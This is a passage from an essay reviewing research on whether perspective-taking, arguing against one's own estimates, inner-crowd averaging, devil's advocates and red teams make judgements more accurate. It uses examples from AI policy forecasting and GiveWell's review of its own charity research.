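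The result is narrower than a headline such as the Association for Psychological Science's "Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open" might suggest. People can change their minds less than another group without becoming more extreme than they were before.

Perspective-taking can do more harm when people are competing. Eyal and colleagues report that in competitive negotiations studied by Epley, Caruso and Bazerman in 2006, people who took an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. A negotiator who expects greed has a reason to take more for herself, so the exercise can make her more selfish as well as more suspicious. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley argues that taking the other side's perspective can polarise countries in conflict. But perspective-taking has increased cooperation and improved the outcome for both sides in negotiations where both lose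 by pursuing only their own interests.

Tuller and others found in 2015 that perspective-taking moderated people's views. In the study by Gamba and colleagues, participants who posed as believers also moved towards the view they had defended. This is compatible with Catapano's result, because Gamba and colleagues did not compare them with people who wrote the same arguments without posing as anyone, and who might have moved even further.

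Together, the studies suggest that imagining an opponent's view is most likely to soften someone's own view when the two share values and could both gain from a deal, and most likely to harden it when their values differ and one side's gain is the other's loss. Tuller's result alone cannot confirm this. A direct test would vary both shared values and the possibility of mutual gain in one experiment.

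### A rival state and an AI agreement

Suppose the analyst's government wants to offer a rival state an agreement under which each side would announce its largest training runs in advance and let foreign inspectors into its data centres. She has to forecast whether the rival will accept, ask for changes or refuse.

Neither condition for softening is likely to hold here, because the two governments may well have different values and each suspects the other would gain from a bad deal. If she only imagines herself as the rival's leader, she may conclude that he will cheat and recommend terms so strict that he refuses them. She would also be imagining one person, when the decision may depend on a foreign ministry, an army and several AI companies that want different things.

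She should start by asking. Officials may not talk to her, but she can question former officials, diplomats who have negotiated with them and researchers who advise them. Her questions need to be specific, because the couples became more accurate only on the statements they had discussed. Gao Wen's remark that development is paramount came from a laboratory director and is weak evidence of whether his government would accept inspectors in return for notice of American training runs.

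A government, unlike a spouse asked for opinions, has reasons to mislead. It may exaggerate its objection to inspections to win concessions. A researcher should therefore compare its answers with what it has accepted in earlier agreements, and ask people who have no stake in the negotiation.

She can then have groups act out the negotiation, with separate players for the rival's foreign ministry, army and AI companies and for her own side. She follows Armstrong's advice and looks for players who have lived and worked in the rival state, because her colleagues would probably reproduce her assumptions. Suppose ten groups play. One accepts the draft, six accept it without the inspections and three refuse.

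If she had thought refusal almost certain, this result gives her a reason to lower that probability. It does not mean that there is a 60% chance of a deal without inspections, because all ten groups read the same briefing. If the briefing leaves out something important, such as a leadership struggle, they will all be wrong for the same reason.

The role-play can also give her new questions to ask. If players in several groups object that inspectors would see military work in the same buildings, she can ask a retired officer who knows how the rival uses its data centres. If he confirms that the military shares those buildings, she might propose inspecting only buildings with no military work. If he says the military has its own data centres, she learns that the objection rested on the players' own assumption about the rival.

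## Whether arguing against oneself makes estimates more accurate

Questioning officials and staging role-plays take time and other people's cooperation. An analyst who has neither can still argue against her own judgement. Psychologists have tested this practice since the 1980s. Their experiments come close to testing steelmanning, but participants usually had to think of reasons they might be wrong, which is easier than building and answering the strongest opposing case.

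### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) started from an idea they credited to Francis Bacon, that people judge badly because they overlook possibilities at odds with their current beliefs. In one of their two experiments, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on both sides of the question of whether it deters murder. People in this position tend to judge a study that contradicts their view more harshly than one that supports it. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

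Considering the opposite reduced the bias more than trying to be fair did, and the same was true in the other experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. A likely reason is that most people think they are already being fair, so being told to be fair gives them nothing new to do. When the analyst reads a report of a training run that produced a nasty surprise, she could ask whether she would have accepted its methods as readily if it had found nothing unusual.

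These experiments measured how evenly people treated evidence, not whether their conclusions about the death penalty were right. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer came closer to numerical estimates by studying anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. That helps if the number was misleading, but an analyst who argues herself out of a well-founded figure will be less accurate.

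### When the average of two guesses beats the first

Later studies kept both judgements. A person estimates a quantity twice and averages the two estimates. Psychologists call these estimates an inner crowd, after the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's guesses is usually closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses.

Suppose that 40 training runs will exceed the memo's limit next year. The analyst guesses 55, thinks of reasons she might be wrong, and then guesses 30. Her guesses are off by 15 and 10, but their mean, 42.5, is off by only 2.5. Suppose she also estimates how many companies will start such a run, and the answer is 5. She guesses 10 and then 40. The mean, 25, is off by 20, while her first guess was off by only 5.

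The average did well on the training runs because the guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth, which researchers call bracketing. But bracketing isn't always enough, and Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, worked out exactly when the average beats the first guess. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the errors of the two guesses, counted as positive when a guess is too high. The average has an error of (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2. If the first guess was too high, the average is closer to the truth whenever

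−3*e*₁ < *e*₂ < *e*₁.

Averaging a second guess with the first reduces the error if the second is on the other side of the truth and less than three times as far from it as the first. If both guesses are on the same side, the second has to be closer to the truth than the first.

The better her first guess is, the narrower the range of second guesses that would help. For the training runs, *e*₁ is 15, so any second guess from 0 to 54 would have improved on 55. For the companies, *e*₁ is 5, and only a second guess from 0 to 9 would have helped.

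### A dispute about historical dates

Herzog and Hertwig tested the idea on 101 students at the University of Basel, who guessed the dates of 40 events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. About half then simply guessed again. The others had to assume that their first date was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and make a second guess on that basis. The researchers also calculated how much accuracy each of these students would have gained by averaging their first guess with another student's instead of with their own second guess.

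| What the first guess was averaged with | Reduction in error | How often the two guesses bracketed the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's plain second guess | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| The same person's guess after questioning their assumptions | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person's first guess | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Questioning their assumptions made 36 of the 50 students who did it more accurate and 12 less accurate. The gain was small. First guesses were typically off by about 131 years, and a 4.1% gain on an error of that size is a little over five years.

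White and Antonakis reanalysed Herzog and Hertwig's data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and concluded that assuming the first answer was wrong had no advantage over just guessing again. Students who just guessed again repeated their first date 20% of the time, compared with under 1% for those who had to assume it was wrong. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median gain across the 40 questions, and repeated answers pull that median towards zero because they produce no gain.

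Comparing students' median gains can mislead, as a simplified example shows. Suppose averaging reduces one student's errors on five questions by −10, 0, 0, 20 and 30 years, where a negative number means the error grew. The zeros are questions on which the student gave the same answer twice. Averaging reduces another student's errors by −20, −10, 10, 20 and 40 years. Both students gain 8 years per question on average, but the median gain is 0 for the first and 10 for the second. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, both groups had improved by 5.1 years.

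In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig conceded that the advantage depends on the measure. They defended their own measure on the grounds that people hesitate to change an answer and the instruction is meant to overcome this. That may be so, but an analyst wants a more accurate answer, and a different one is useful only if it helps her get there. If both groups end up 5.1 years closer to the truth, she may as well guess again without arguing against herself.

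Later tests have done little to restore the original result. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting “wisdom of crowds in one mind”*, Fujisaki, Honda and Ueda (2017) asked 452 people in Japan eight general-knowledge questions. Questioning their assumptions reduced people's errors by 2.2%, which was reliably better than a plain second guess. In a smaller experiment with 77 students, the reduction was 2.1%, which could have been chance. A simpler instruction, to guess what people in general would say, did at least as well in both experiments and took the students about a third less time.

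Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people to estimate quantities such as the lifespans and brain weights of animals. Averaging a person's first and second guesses improved on the first only slightly more than half the time, and considering the opposite made no detectable difference to that rate. Some participants instead estimated the figures for two similar animals they knew well and used those to revise their first guess. Gomilsek and colleagues concluded that this helped more than considering the opposite, though it did not improve a larger share of answers. A policy analyst could similarly revise her forecast for a rule by looking up what happened under two rules that resemble it.

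A group that relies on second guesses alone may do worse still. The preprint *From inner diversity to outer crowds* reanalyses several datasets to compare the error of crowds' first and second guesses. Repeating the estimate made almost no difference, and questioning assumptions made crowds less accurate on average. A think tank that has its staff do this exercise should therefore keep their first estimates.

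### Guessing as a friend who disagrees

Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, tested another way to move people away from their first guess. Participants answered questions such as what percentage of its oil Saudi Arabia consumes, and then answered again as a friend with whom they often disagreed. In five experiments with 6,425 people, the average of these two guesses was more accurate than the average of two guesses made from their own perspective. The researchers write in Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* that answering as a friend who usually agreed with the participant did no better than guessing again.

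Imagining a friend's answer can improve an estimate even if the friend would really answer differently. The imagined answer only needs an error different enough from that of the first estimate that averaging the two helps. This is consistent with the experiments in which imagining someone else's view failed to reveal what that person thought.

Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalysed the data and called the benefit illusory. Fiechter objected that the original analysis had allowed for differences in people's accuracy and in the questions' difficulty, but not for the possibility that the friend's perspective helps on some questions and hurts on others.

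Suppose researchers put six questions to thousands of people, and the friend's perspective reduces the average error on them by 12, 9, 1, 0, −2 and −8 points. The mean gain is 2. With thousands of answers per question, the researchers can be almost certain of that figure for these six questions. But they want to know whether the method works on questions in general, and they have only six results, which vary widely. The standard error of the mean, roughly how far it would typically move with six new questions, is 3, so the results could easily fit a true gain of zero. To reduce this uncertainty, the researchers would need more questions, because recruiting another thousand people would hardly help.

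Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, point out that one of the original experiments had 880 participants but only ten questions. Under the stricter analysis, it had a 27% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Fiechter's failure to find a gain in that experiment is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

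They ran three more experiments with 2,884 people. For the first two they wrote 120 questions, all with answers between 0% and 100%, and gave each participant ten. They measured the benefit of averaging as the fall in mean squared error, which means squaring each error in percentage points before taking the mean.

| | First experiment: guessed again | First experiment: guessed as the friend | Second experiment: guessed again | Second experiment: guessed as the friend |
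|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses that bracketed the truth | 21% | 36% | 18% | 42% |
| Correlation between the two guesses | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Fall in mean squared error | 56.6 | 76.8 | 44.1 | 73.2 |

Taking the friend's perspective made the two guesses differ much more in both experiments. Its advantage in accuracy could have been due to chance in the first experiment and was barely statistically significant in the second.

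Van de Calseyde and Efendić then ranked the questions by how far off people's first guesses were. The advantage of taking a friend's perspective grew as the questions got harder, and they conclude that it helps on difficult questions and hurts on easy ones. They had not planned this analysis before the first experiment, but preregistered it for the second and found the same pattern.

Herzog and Hertwig's arithmetic makes the pattern plausible. People who imagine a friend who disagrees tend to move far from their first guess. If that guess was already close, a big move in either direction will probably overshoot, as the guess of 40 companies did. If it was far off, a big move has much more room to improve the estimate.

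Squaring the errors also gives more weight to changes in large errors. Cutting an error from 40 points to 30 lowers the squared error by 700, whereas raising one from 5 points to 15 adds only 200. A method could therefore reduce the average squared error while making more answers worse than better.

### Whether AI forecasts are difficult questions

An analyst can use this finding only if she knows in advance which of her questions are difficult. She can't rank them by the error of people's first guesses without already knowing the answers. Van de Calseyde and Efendić got similar results when they ranked questions by how widely first guesses varied, which an analyst can measure by asking her colleagues. But a question can be difficult even when people agree on the answer. In one example the researchers give, nearly everyone thinks the answer is about 20% when it is 55%.

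Questions about the pace of AI progress are probably among the difficult ones, since superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated it in the 2022 tournament. But only some imagined friends would have helped them, and forecasters cannot choose the right friend without some idea of which way they are wrong. A superforecaster who imagined a friend at an AI company would probably have made better estimates, but imagining a friend convinced that progress was about to stall would have made the estimates even worse.

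Most of the evidence also comes from trivia questions. Herzog and Hertwig mention one exception, in which people predicted the results of the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election, first from their own perspective and then from that of someone unlike them. Averaging the two predictions improved accuracy by an amount similar to that for historical dates. But Swiss elections happen every four years under much the same rules, so past results help keep people's second guesses from being wildly wrong. Forecasters of advanced AI have no such series of results to guide them.

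Probabilities raise another problem because the outcome is always 1 or 0, so two estimates can never fall on opposite sides of it. Averaging can still correct overconfidence over a series of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to events that happen 60% of the time. If she averages this with an opponent's 0.5, she gets 0.7, and her expected Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.25.

Arguing against one's own estimate is much riskier when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. Van de Calseyde and Efendić found this when they asked what percentage of American adults owned a mobile phone. Taking the perspective of a friend who disagreed made the average of people's two estimates less accurate, because the correct answer, 95%, left much more room for estimates to be too low than too high.

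A superforecaster who puts the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% might imagine a friend who would say 20%, and average the two. Her new estimate would be 10.2%, about 27 times the old one. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead would give 3%. That method treats a move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as about as large as one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Both averages are far worse than her first estimate if the true risk is well under 1%, but better if it is around 10%, and she can't learn from the trivia experiments which is the case.

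### Asking a second person

Herzog and Hertwig found that another person's guess improved accuracy more than a second guess of one's own, as did Gomilsek and colleagues. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) compared the two on a much larger scale. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many pearls, diamonds or chips were in a giant plastic champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Players submitted almost 1.2 million guesses, and about 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

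Averaging several guesses from one player improved accuracy only slightly. The average of ten guesses from one person was less accurate than the average of one guess each from two people. Even averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been only about as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.6 to 2.1 people, depending on the year and the players included.

The reason lies in the kinds of error that averaging can remove. Van Dolder and van den Assem treat each guess as the truth plus three errors:

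- a bias *μ* that everyone shares
- a personal bias, which differs between people with variance *τ*²
- random noise, which differs between one person's guesses with variance *σ*².

Someone who averages endless guesses of their own gets rid of the noise but keeps both biases, so their expected squared error is *μ*² + *τ*². Averaging one guess from each of *T* people reduces the personal biases as well, which gives *μ*² + (*τ*² + *σ*²)/*T*. The two are equal when

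*T* = 1 + *σ*²/*τ*².

After adjusting for players' improvement with practice, the researchers found that personal bias varied about twice as much as noise. *T* is then 1.5, so one person guessing alone could never match two people.

Arguing against themselves might have reduced some players' personal bias, but the casino did not ask anyone to do it. All the players were looking at the same glass, whereas the analyst and Daniel know different things about training runs, so his estimate is probably more useful to her than another player's guess would have been.

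Adding other people's guesses, even a hundred thousand of them, can't remove a bias that everyone shares. Players guessing such large numbers were often wrong by multiples of the true value, so the researchers combined guesses by averaging their logarithms. The combined guess was still 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. If everyone who forecasts AI progress extrapolates from the same few charts, asking more forecasters will not correct an error in those charts.

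People who have nobody else to ask seem to benefit from waiting before they make a second guess. Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when players submitted both at the same time, and by about 30% when they submitted them more than five weeks apart. The players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways, but it takes an analyst little effort to write down an estimate, make another a month later and average the two.

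### Giving other people's numbers enough weight

An analyst who asks for other people's estimates may still give them too little weight. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *When Guessing What Another Person Would Say Is Better Than Giving Your Own Opinion*, had people make an estimate and then showed them a sample of other people's estimates. Participants stayed close to their first estimate when revising it, but when they were asked to guess what another judge would estimate from the same information, they weighted the opinions more equally and were more accurate.

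Suppose the analyst guesses that 25 training runs will exceed the limit, four other people guess 45 on average, and the actual number is 40. If she gives her own guess as much weight as the other four together, her estimate is 35. If she asks herself what a newcomer would conclude from the five guesses, she may weight them equally and get 41. Equal weighting would be a mistake if she knew much more than the others, but people tend to assume too readily that they know more.

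The exercise worked because participants had real opinions to consider. Imagining another judge stopped them from favouring an estimate merely because it was their own, though it gave them no new information about the quantity.

### Forecasting training

In the early 2010s, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project as an entry in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. To test whether training improved forecasts of real events, they randomly assigned volunteers to receive forecasting training or none. The trained forecasters learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Later training also advised them to let other perspectives inform their forecasts.

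Trained forecasters had better average Brier scores than untrained ones. Because the training was randomly assigned, the training as a whole very probably caused the difference. But each trained forecaster received a package of advice, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the advice about other perspectives. If learning about base rates improved the average score by 0.03 and imagining opponents worsened it by 0.01, the training would still show an improvement of 0.02, which could be mistaken for evidence that steelmanning helps.

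To separate the two, researchers would need four groups: one that learns about base rates, one that practises arguing against its own forecasts, one that does both and one that does neither. Fiechter's objection would apply here too, so they would need many forecasting questions as well as many forecasters. They should also include some questions on which people's first forecasts are already good, because arguing against oneself is most likely to do harm there.

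## Whether assigned critics make groups and analysts more accurate

An analyst who argues against herself can use only what she already knows. Her organisation can instead give the job to someone else, often a devil's advocate. Researchers have compared groups with and without such a critic since the 1970s, and most of their results favour the critic. But they have defined a "better" decision so differently that only some of the experiments are evidence about accuracy.

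### Plans that assessors preferred

Many early experiments gave small groups a business problem and told them how to discuss it. In devil's advocacy, some members propose a plan and others attack it. In dialectical inquiry, some members propose a plan, others draw up a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. In the consensus approach, everyone talks until they agree.

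David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared the three methods in 1986. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) reports that earlier research had favoured the two adversarial methods, and uses new data to explain why. Groups using either adversarial method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their members had produced on average, but consensus groups did not.

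A problem of this kind has no answer key, so "quality" meant how good the recommendations and assumptions seemed to the assessors. Such ratings have some value, because an assessor can spot a contradiction or a forgotten competitor. But a group that has spent an hour answering objections will probably write a more thorough plan, whether or not the plan would work. If a devil's advocate attacked the invented memo and a panel of former legislators then raised its mark from 6 to 8, the memo would probably deal with more objections, but the panel still wouldn't know whether large training runs are dangerous.

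Beating the members' average is also a modest standard. If three people's individual plans score 4, 5 and 9, a group plan that scores 7 beats their average of 6, but the group would have done better to adopt the plan that scored 9.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 review combined the research on devil's advocacy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* uses an "expert-based" approach without conflict as its baseline. The advocate's advantage over that approach might come simply from having a second opinion.

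One-off experiments may also underestimate these methods. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied middle managers over a longer period. Later researchers cite it as evidence that structured debate works better with practice, since people at first find it odd to argue for something they don't believe.

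Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that the usual experiments on devil's advocacy have a more serious limit, because they give every group member the same information. Any improvement could therefore come from each person thinking harder about facts everyone already had. That is useful, but people mainly hold meetings because they know different things.

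### Groups whose members hold different evidence

Psychologists study this situation with a task called a hidden profile. Each member of a group gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a poor option, and the group can discover the best one only by putting the unshared facts together. In the 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus that introduced the task, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided among the members.

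*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used a hidden profile task to test whether real disagreement helps. Students in groups of three had to choose a long-distance pilot for an airline from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as an ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-all.

| | In all the evidence | In one member's share of it |
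|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 7 advantages, 3 disadvantages | 3 advantages, 3 disadvantages |
| Candidates A, B and D, each | 4 advantages, 6 disadvantages | 4 advantages, 2 disadvantages |

Candidate C is the best, but looks the worst to each member because each sees only a share of the evidence. In a preliminary test, 87% of people who saw all the evidence chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw one member's share.

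The participants chose a candidate privately before meeting, and the researchers used these choices to form the groups. They told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that members held different facts. These are the results for the 135 groups in the analysis:

| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
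| They disagreed, and nobody chose C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one of them chose C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the evidence | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups whose members initially disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the evidence, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that initially agreed. One of the groups that initially agreed discussed no evidence. Having a single dissenter helped as much as having a three-way split.

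Disagreement helped even when no member favoured the best candidate, C, but that effect was only just statistically significant, and choosing among the four candidates at random would have been right 25% of the time. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit, with 12% of divided groups and 24% of united ones choosing the best option. The gain was larger when one member already favoured C. If each of these groups had adopted the choice of a randomly chosen member, only a third would have been right, so the member who favoured C did more than add a vote.

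The assignment was not fully random, because the researchers couldn't control who preferred C. People who preferred C may have been better at weighing evidence, or at arguing, than those who did not.

### Appointed critics in the same kind of task

Greitemeyer and colleagues tested whether appointed advocates could produce the same benefit as in the pilot experiment, where nobody had been assigned a view to argue. They gave 28 groups of three students four decisions, such as which flat to rent, with three options each. In half the groups, each member had to argue for each option in turn, for three minutes at a time. The rotation mattered because someone who knows a drawback of a flat will not mention it while arguing for that flat. The other groups talked freely.

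The advocates discussed more of the evidence, 60% compared with 53%. By the third and fourth decisions, they also brought up more of the facts that only one member knew. But their decisions did not improve significantly. Across all the groups, the best option was chosen only 7% of the time in the first three decisions, which were hidden profiles. No group chose the best option unless at least one member had preferred it at the start. In 74 of 81 cases, the group chose the option most of its members had already favoured.

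With 14 groups on each side, the experiment had only about a 51% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so it can't rule out a useful effect. It does show that people can bring up more evidence without using it. A red team that measures its success by the number of points it raises could have the same problem.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, also studied teams with divided information, but found that those using devil's advocacy made better decisions than those that talked freely. The devil's advocacy teams also had more personal friction, which Waddell and colleagues thought might make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers warn that the gain may shrink when the hidden facts are harder to uncover. That difficulty might explain the different result in the flat-hunting groups, whose members all began with the same wrong choice in 76% of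 the hidden-profile decisions.

### Why a real dissenter may help more

Two sets of experiments directly compared appointed dissenters with real ones. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. The groups either agreed at the start or included a dissenting minority, and some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement reduced confirmation bias in the groups' search for information more than devil's advocacy did. The researchers measured only what information people looked for, so the result does not show that decisions improved.

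The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared how people respond to sincere dissenters and to assigned devil's advocates. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each saw arguments that the researchers had written in advance but presented as coming from other participants. In some sessions, one of these fictional participants, B, argued for a high award while the others favoured a low one. The real participants learned either that B believed this or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

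When the participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had heard a devil's advocate tended to give more reasons for the view they already held. In a second experiment, from 2001, Nemeth and colleagues counted and rated people's solutions to a problem. A real dissenter led to better results than a devil's advocate, even one known to believe what they were arguing. Neither experiment measured accuracy, but the first is good evidence that people react to more than the content of an argument.

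Part of the reason may be that nobody can change the mind of someone who is only pretending. The Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* argues that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, whereas a role-player can't be argued with in the same way. If a colleague plays a small developer and says that approval will take too long, the analyst can give a weak reply and he will move on to his next point, whereas Daniel would ask her who was going to pay for the computers.

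A real dissenter may also make people less sure of themselves. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that confidence helped explain their results. If a sensible colleague reads the same file and reaches a different conclusion, that is some evidence that the file is less clear than it seemed, unless the director told him to disagree.

Finally, a real dissenter may know something the rest of the group doesn't, as Daniel did about rented computers. An appointed critic without that knowledge would have to find it, for example by asking him.

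However, organisations can't produce authentic dissent on demand. Greitemeyer and colleagues note that a manager can build it into a group only if the membership isn't fixed and people's views are known beforehand. The clerk who chose the memo's critics had both advantages, which the board of a small think tank may lack.

### When the group was right to begin with

Hidden-profile tasks make dissent look more useful than it is in ordinary work, where the first answer is often right. Researchers design these tasks so that most people start with the wrong answer, which means anything that makes the group reconsider is likely to help.

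Suppose dissent raises a group's chance of success from 7% to 26% when its first answer is wrong, as in the pilot experiment, but lowers it from 95% to 85% when its first answer is right. The second pair of figures is invented. If the first answer is right 80% of the time, groups without dissent succeed 77% of the time and groups with dissent 73%. Dissent would raise the overall success rate only if the first answer were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

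Greitemeyer and colleagues checked for this danger in their fourth task, in which each member's facts already favoured the best option, and 89% of groups chose it. They found no significant sign that advocacy led groups away from the right answer, though again the experiment was small. A think tank can't run this test on its own memos, because it doesn't know which of its first answers are right. It can at least save its critics for the kinds of questions its staff have often got wrong.

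### Pairs who have to agree on a number

Disagreement can help with estimates too, if people are willing to take the other person's view into account. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011), in *Two to Tango*, paired 66 Israeli business students and asked them to estimate nine figures, such as what an average family of four spends on food each month. Each student made an estimate, saw the partner's, and could then revise. Next, the pair had to agree on a joint figure. Half the pairs discussed it, while the others could only exchange written numbers until they converged. Each student then gave a final estimate alone.

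Students who saw a partner's estimate moved only 30% of the way towards it on average. Within any given pair, they were more likely to favour their own estimate on the questions where the two disagreed most. Averaging would often help on those questions, because estimates that are far apart are more likely to fall on either side of the truth.

First estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4. After participants saw their partner's number, the factor fell to 2.1, about what simple averaging would have achieved. For joint estimates, it was just under 2.

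Pairs of students who discussed their estimates reduced their error more than pairs who only exchanged numbers. The difference came from pairs whose first estimates were both too high or both too low. The average of two such estimates can't be more accurate than the better one, so the pair has to work out which is better, and students who could explain their estimates often succeeded. They also kept most of the gain in their final estimates, while students who had only exchanged numbers were no more accurate at the end than when they first revised.

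Telling students the right answer after each question made them no more willing to listen to their partners and no more accurate. Minson and colleagues also studied competitive ballroom dancers who had long danced together. Both partners tended to overestimate how well they had performed, and conferring did not correct this. Two colleagues who have spent years on the same AI forecasts may also share a bias that conferring does not correct.

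In the last study, some people asked how their partners had arrived at an estimate, and others explained their own. Asking led people to concede more and improved accuracy more than explaining did. A meeting between the analyst and her critic might therefore work better if each has to question the other before defending their own view. Neither would have to argue for a view they don't hold, as a devil's advocate does.

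### Techniques for intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies teach their analysts several methods of self-criticism. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each item of evidence, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. She prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it, because a piece of evidence may fit several explanations equally well.

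The simplest form of the method can go wrong because it counts the items of evidence against each explanation without weighing them. Suppose a company has halted a training run, and an analyst initially thinks it equally likely that the company found a danger or ran out of money. Two items count slightly against danger, because each is 0.8 times as likely if the company found a danger as if it ran out of money. A third counts heavily against money trouble, because it is only a tenth as likely if the company ran out of money as if it found a danger. A simple count favours money trouble, which has one item against it rather than two. But if the items are independent, the odds in favour of danger are 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86%.

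Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the method on working intelligence analysts, whom they randomly assigned to use it or not. The task had a correct probabilistic answer, so they could measure error. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. In a related trial by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami, the method did not improve accuracy either. Adjusting analysts' probabilities to make them consistent with each other did improve it, as did averaging several analysts' estimates.

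As a possible explanation, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Philip Tetlock argue that such techniques usually target one bias and have no way of detecting the opposite one. A method that reduces overconfidence can therefore leave people underconfident. If an analyst gives 90% to events that happen 90% of the time, her expected Brier score is 0.09. If a technique leads her to say 70% instead, her score worsens to 0.13. Chang and colleagues also doubt that breaking a judgement into dozens of small ones makes it more reliable, because each cell in the table is another chance to make a mistake.

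A RAND review by Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce found that US agencies did not systematically check whether their techniques worked. In a small comparison of intelligence reports, those written with the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than the others. Wider coverage helps readers prepare for surprises, but the comparison didn't show which reports were more often right.

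Research on the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed, has the same gap. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that it reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising the plan did, but they did not measure accuracy. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with.

### GiveWell's review of its own research

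GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends grants to charities based on how much good it thinks a dollar will do, has published an unusually full account of a red team's results. Its four top charities provide malaria drugs, mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for vaccination, and by 2024 they had received over a billion dollars on its advice.

GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes a review held between August and November 2023. About five research staff, most of whom had little experience of the programmes under review, spent two weeks full-time on each charity. Another five to seven colleagues answered their questions and assessed their arguments. One to four outside experts also commented on each charity.

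The reviewers found nothing that overturned the case for any of the four, but they reported four mistakes and ten issues GiveWell had neglected. One mistake was relying on a single source for death rates. A United Nations estimate of malaria deaths among young children in Chad was about 2.5 times the one GiveWell used. The other mistakes were underestimating how many people would get nets and other help from elsewhere, ignoring overlap between programmes, and talking too little to outside experts.

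GiveWell also predicted that the review would lead it to make $5m to $40m of grants in 2024 that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and to withhold a similar amount, out of about $325m. Its follow-up, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, reports about $37m in added grants and $20m withheld, out of about $340m. More than $29m in new money went to malaria programmes in Chad, and GiveWell did not renew a $20m campaign for nets in the Nigerian state of Anambra.

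These totals are partly guesses, because GiveWell had to estimate how much the review contributed to each decision. If it turned down a $10m grant and thought the decision was 70% due to the review, it would count $7m. Some of the work had begun before the review, and GiveWell might have spotted other problems without it.

Finding an error did not always change a grant. GiveWell had assumed that 5–10% of people would have nets without its campaigns. It now thinks that 23–29% of children under five in four African countries would use nets from other sources, though the two figures measure slightly different things. The new estimate made the campaigns look 20–25% less cost-effective, but still good enough to fund.

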